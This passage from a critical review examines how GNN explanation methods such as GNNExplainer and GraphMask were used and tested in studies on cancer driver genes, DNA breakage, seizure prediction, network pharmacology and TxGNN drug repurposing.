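| Message passing and features network | 0.756 |
| Message passing and partners network | 0.788 |
| All three | 0.790 |
| Both ordinary networks, no message passing | 0.602 |

The features network added almost nothing, but this doesn't mean that features are unimportant, because the message-passing part receives them too.

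Li and colleagues explained predictions using GNNExplainer with an edge mask and a feature mask. Their formula multiplies the whole adjacency matrix by the edge mask, but they built SGCD with PyG, whose GNNExplainer only weakens messages. If they used that version unchanged, the partners network would still receive every edge.

Although the method scores features, Li and colleagues discuss groups of connected genes, which they call modules. The modules for MET and ALK, two driver genes in lung cancer, share the genes STAT3, SHC1 and GRB2. STAT3 is a known driver. SGCD ranks SHC1 and GRB2 among its top 50 predictions, and Li and colleagues consider them promising candidates because they appear in these modules.

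The modules don't show which measurements led SGCD to flag MET and ALK. This matters because, as Li and colleagues point out, the two genes cause cancer in different ways. MET can be mutated or present in extra copies, for example, while ALK usually fuses with another gene. A drawing of the two genes' shared partners emphasizes what they have in common, whereas feature scores might have shown whether SGCD relied on MET's copy number.

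As a check, Li and colleagues compared the modules of predicted driver genes with those of other genes and found that the drivers' modules were more alike in structure. This shows that the two groups' modules differ, but testing whether SGCD needs a module's edges would require deleting them and running SGCD again.

### Contacts between stretches of DNA

*A graph neural network-based interpretable framework* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses a GNN to predict where both strands of a DNA molecule break. Each node is a stretch of 5,000 DNA letters. An edge joins two stretches of the same chromosome that a laboratory method called Hi-C found close together in the cell nucleus. The study kept almost every such contact that Hi-C had detected at least twice.

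Randomly discarding 80% of the Hi-C data reduced the model's AUC only from 0.925 to 0.861. The predictions are therefore fairly robust to noisy edges, but the explanations may not be.

Each node has 1,346 features. Of these, 1,344 are the frequencies of all possible sequences of three, four or five DNA letters (4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵). The other two measure how accessible the node's stretch of DNA is and how strongly it binds CTCF, a protein that helps to form DNA loops.

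GNNExplainer ranked CTCF as the most important feature and accessibility as the second, which fits earlier research on where DNA breaks. It also ranked contacts, and for each stretch Sun and colleagues kept a connected subgraph of up to ten of the most important ones. A stretch has 91 direct contacts on average, but only 1.6 of them appeared in its explanation. The other contacts in the explanation branched out from those few neighbours. Sun and colleagues call this shape a "bottleneck" and propose it as a new structural unit associated with fragile DNA.

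Some of this shape may come from how Sun and colleagues built the explanations. An average stretch has about 9,400 contacts two steps away, roughly 100 times as many as it has direct ones, so a connected set of ten contacts could easily include only one or two direct ones. They compared the explanations with random subgraphs of similar size and found that two branching patterns accounted for more than 80% of the explanations but were not enriched in the random subgraphs. This is decent evidence that GNNExplainer didn't choose contacts at random, but the patterns could still reflect how the GNN passes messages. One could check this by training the same GNN on shuffled labels and seeing whether the bottlenecks remain.

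Some stretches break even though they have neither CTCF nor accessible DNA, and Sun and colleagues suggest that a direct neighbour in the explanation can have these signals instead. Neither an edge mask nor a shared feature mask could show that features and contacts work together in this way, as with bromine and its motif in the AMIGA example.

Sun and colleagues support this idea with the original measurements, in which both signals were stronger in the highlighted neighbours of stretches that break than in those of stretches that don't. The GNN may or may not use this difference. Removing the CTCF signal from one neighbour and rerunning the GNN would test this directly.

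Sun and colleagues also checked the highlighted contacts against known DNA structures. The direct contacts were more likely than random ones to be known loops, and nearly 80% lay within a single domain, a region of DNA that mostly contacts itself. This makes the explanations plausible, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that these contacts can be "structural determinants" of breaks, because nobody disrupted the contacts in cells to see whether fewer breaks occurred.

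### Brain connections before a seizure

The explanation of a seizure-prediction model, unlike those of the other two models, masks only edges. *Directed graph neural networks with partial directed coherence for seizure prediction* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a GNN to distinguish five-second brain recordings made 10 to 15 minutes before a seizure from recordings made more than two hours from any seizure. The main group was 68 patients whose seizures had stopped after surgery, which is good evidence that doctors had correctly identified where the seizures began.

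The nodes are 28 electrodes on the scalp. An edge from one electrode to another means that the first one's recent signal helps to predict the second one's. Zhao and colleagues kept an edge only if it was stronger than 95% of the values from 1,000 randomized versions of the signals. On average, 568 of the 28 × 27 = 756 possible edges passed this test, while about 38 would pass even if no electrode influenced any other.

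The GNN was 97.7% accurate when the training data included other seizures from the same patients, but 82.8% accurate on new patients.

GNNExplainer learned one weight for each connection and left the node features intact. This suits the researchers' aim of finding how the network changes around the tissue where seizures begin. But these weights can't show which property of an electrode's signal mattered, such as its strength or rhythm.

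Like most GNNs, this one would still use the features to make its prediction if every connection were removed, and the signals alone may well be enough to predict seizures. A model that used the signals' frequencies without a connection graph was 96.5% accurate, only slightly worse than the GNN.

The main finding was that electrodes over the seizure-causing tissue received stronger incoming connections than other electrodes, in both the full network and the explanations. Outgoing connections mostly didn't differ. The agreement between the full network and the explanations is partly a result of two choices in the method:

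- The final score of a connection is its mask weight times its strength. A connection with weight 0.6 and strength 0.8 scores 0.48, ahead of one with weight 0.9 and strength 0.4, which scores 0.36. Strong connections therefore tend to stay in the explanation.
- Zhao and colleagues kept the top 30% of connections because this was the smallest share at which eight measures of network structure changed in the same direction as in the full network. They then reported that the explanations preserved the full network's structure.

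The explanations are also quite large. They contain 30% of the 568 arrows among the 28 electrodes, or about 170, and some of the published diagrams show only the 15 strongest.

The best evidence for the mask comes from a test that deleted or kept 10% to 80% of the connections. Deleting GNNExplainer's top connections lowered accuracy more than deleting those chosen by integrated gradients, another gradient method or chance, and keeping only its top connections preserved accuracy better. This is good evidence that the mask ranks connections faithfully, and neither of the other two studies describes a similar test. The test doesn't show how much the predictions depended on the features, because it never removed them.

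### Implausible edges

In *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim (2026) review explainers for networks of drugs, proteins and diseases. They warn that GNNExplainer can select edges that are statistically important but biologically implausible, because its objective contains no information about biology. For example, GNNExplainer would keep edges linking a drug to a disease through two proteins that never occur in the same tissue if those edges made the prediction more certain.

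An implausible edge in an explanation may be the explainer's error, or the GNN may really rely on it. Allemailem and colleagues describe a faithful explanation of a spurious shortcut as useless. That seems too harsh, because the explanation gives us a good reason not to trust the model. An explainer that could return only plausible edges would hide the shortcut.

Researchers study some genes and drugs far more than others, so databases contain more edges for them. A GNN could learn to favour well-connected nodes as a shortcut, whatever those nodes do. Message passing can add to the problem because more routes run through hubs, which are nodes with many edges. A protein with 200 neighbours is in the middle of 19,900 two-step routes between pairs of its neighbours, compared with ten for a protein with five neighbours.

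SGCD could have this problem. Li and colleagues chose their examples of non-driver genes by excluding genes that appear in databases of cancer genes, other disease genes and biological pathways. The remaining genes are probably less studied on average, and so have fewer recorded interactions. SGCD also takes each gene's list of partners directly as input, which shows how many partners the gene has. Including that list raised AUPRC by about 0.03, and the gain could come from which partners a gene has or from how many.

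The MET and ALK modules share the genes SHC1 and GRB2. These encode adaptor proteins, which relay signals from many different receptors, so they might turn up in the modules of many other genes.

A high number of connections isn't always misleading. Allemailem and colleagues give the example of p53 and AKT, two hubs that really are central to whether cells survive. They suggest several ways to tell the difference:

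- Train a model on each node's number of connections alone and see how close it comes to the full model.
- Rewire the graph while preserving every node's number of connections, and see whether the predictions and explanations change.
- Compare each explanation with random subgraphs whose nodes have similar numbers of connections.

None of these tests can fully correct for uneven research, because they all start from the recorded graph. A full correction requires evidence from outside the literature, such as experimental screens. Of the 315 genes that SGCD predicted as potential drivers, 253 appear in a database of cancer genes extracted from publications, and 220 appear in a database of genetic screens. The overlap with the screens is better evidence against popularity bias, although we'd also need to know how many randomly chosen genes appear in that database. Both comparisons test SGCD's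 predictions, not its explanations.

Allemailem and colleagues made no new measurements, and they call the bias towards well-connected nodes plausible but not universal. Their review is a good reason to run these tests, but it doesn't establish that any of the three models is biased.

### TxGNN's paths from drugs to diseases

*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) trains a GNN called TxGNN to find new uses for existing drugs. Its input is a knowledge graph, a network of recorded facts about drugs, diseases, genes and other medical concepts. The graph has 123,527 nodes and about 8 million edges of 29 types. TxGNN ranks drugs for 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug.

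An explanation that uses only topology omits little here, because each node starts with a vector of random numbers and has no measured properties for a feature mask to score. The readable information is in the node names and edge types, and a path can show both.

TxGNN's explainer gives every edge a score from 0 to 1 using GraphMask, which replaces unneeded messages with a learned baseline. An interactive tool shows clinicians the high-scoring paths between a drug and a disease. For example, TxGNN suggested amyl nitrite for a rare disorder in which the body retains too much water. The path runs from amyl nitrite through the gene NPR1, congestive heart failure and the gene AVPR2 to the disorder, which mutations in AVPR2 cause.

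Huang and colleagues tested whether TxGNN's predictions depend on the edges that its explainer selects. Keeping only edges with scores above 0.5, which were 14.9% of the graph, lowered AUPRC from 0.890 to 0.886. Keeping only the other 85.1% lowered it to 0.628. This is strong evidence that the selected edges matter as a group. But about 1.2 million of the graph's 8 million edges were selected, and a clinician sees only a few of them. The test doesn't show that any single path is enough to produce a prediction.

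A path may also omit an important step. TxGNN mixes each disease's vector with the vectors of similar diseases, and the share that comes from the similar diseases is

c = 0.7 · e^(−0.7n) + 0.2

where n is the disease's number of connections of the relevant type. With five connections, the share is 22%. With none, it is 90%, so for a disease with no known treatment, the prediction depends mostly on other diseases. GraphMask's gates act on messages and not on this mixing step. A path through genes could therefore look like the whole reason for a prediction that came largely from the disease's resemblance to others.

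### What clinicians gained from the paths

Huang and colleagues also tested the tool with 12 medical experts: five physicians, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. Each expert judged whether 16 of TxGNN's predictions were correct, and 12 of them were. Some predictions came with path explanations and others with only TxGNN's confidence score.

| Measure | Result with explanations |
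| --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the experts' judgments | 46% higher (p = 0.044) |
| Confidence in their judgments | 49% higher (p = 0.004) |
| Time spent on each prediction | longer (p = 0.001) |

Afterwards, 11 of the 12 agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable. Eight said they would not rely on the predictions without explanations. An earlier comparison of three ways to display explanations had also found that users preferred paths.

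These results are encouraging for readability and trust, and the accuracy result goes further than the study in which chemists only picked the drawing they liked best. However, Huang and colleagues did not adjust for testing several outcomes. A standard correction for three tests would require a p-value below about 0.017, which the gains in confidence and time would meet but the gain in accuracy would not.

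The accuracy result has a second problem. Since 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, an expert who accepted all of them would be right 75% of the time, so explanations could raise accuracy just by making experts more willing to agree with TxGNN. Separate results for the four incorrect predictions would help show whether the paths also helped experts reject bad suggestions, although four is a small number.

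The study also can't show whether the paths were faithful. A path gives an expert medical facts, such as which gene a drug targets, and these can help even if TxGNN did not use them. Huang and colleagues could test this by showing some experts equally readable paths with low GraphMask scores. If those paths helped just as much, the benefit would come from the medical facts and not from learning how TxGNN made its prediction.

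Huang and colleagues compared the paths with medical evidence for three rare diseases and found that they agreed. Allemailem and colleagues accept this as support for the tool's usefulness but point out that it doesn't experimentally confirm the proposed mechanisms. The agreement is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because the knowledge graph is built from medical findings, so many paths through it would agree with the literature whether or not TxGNN used them.
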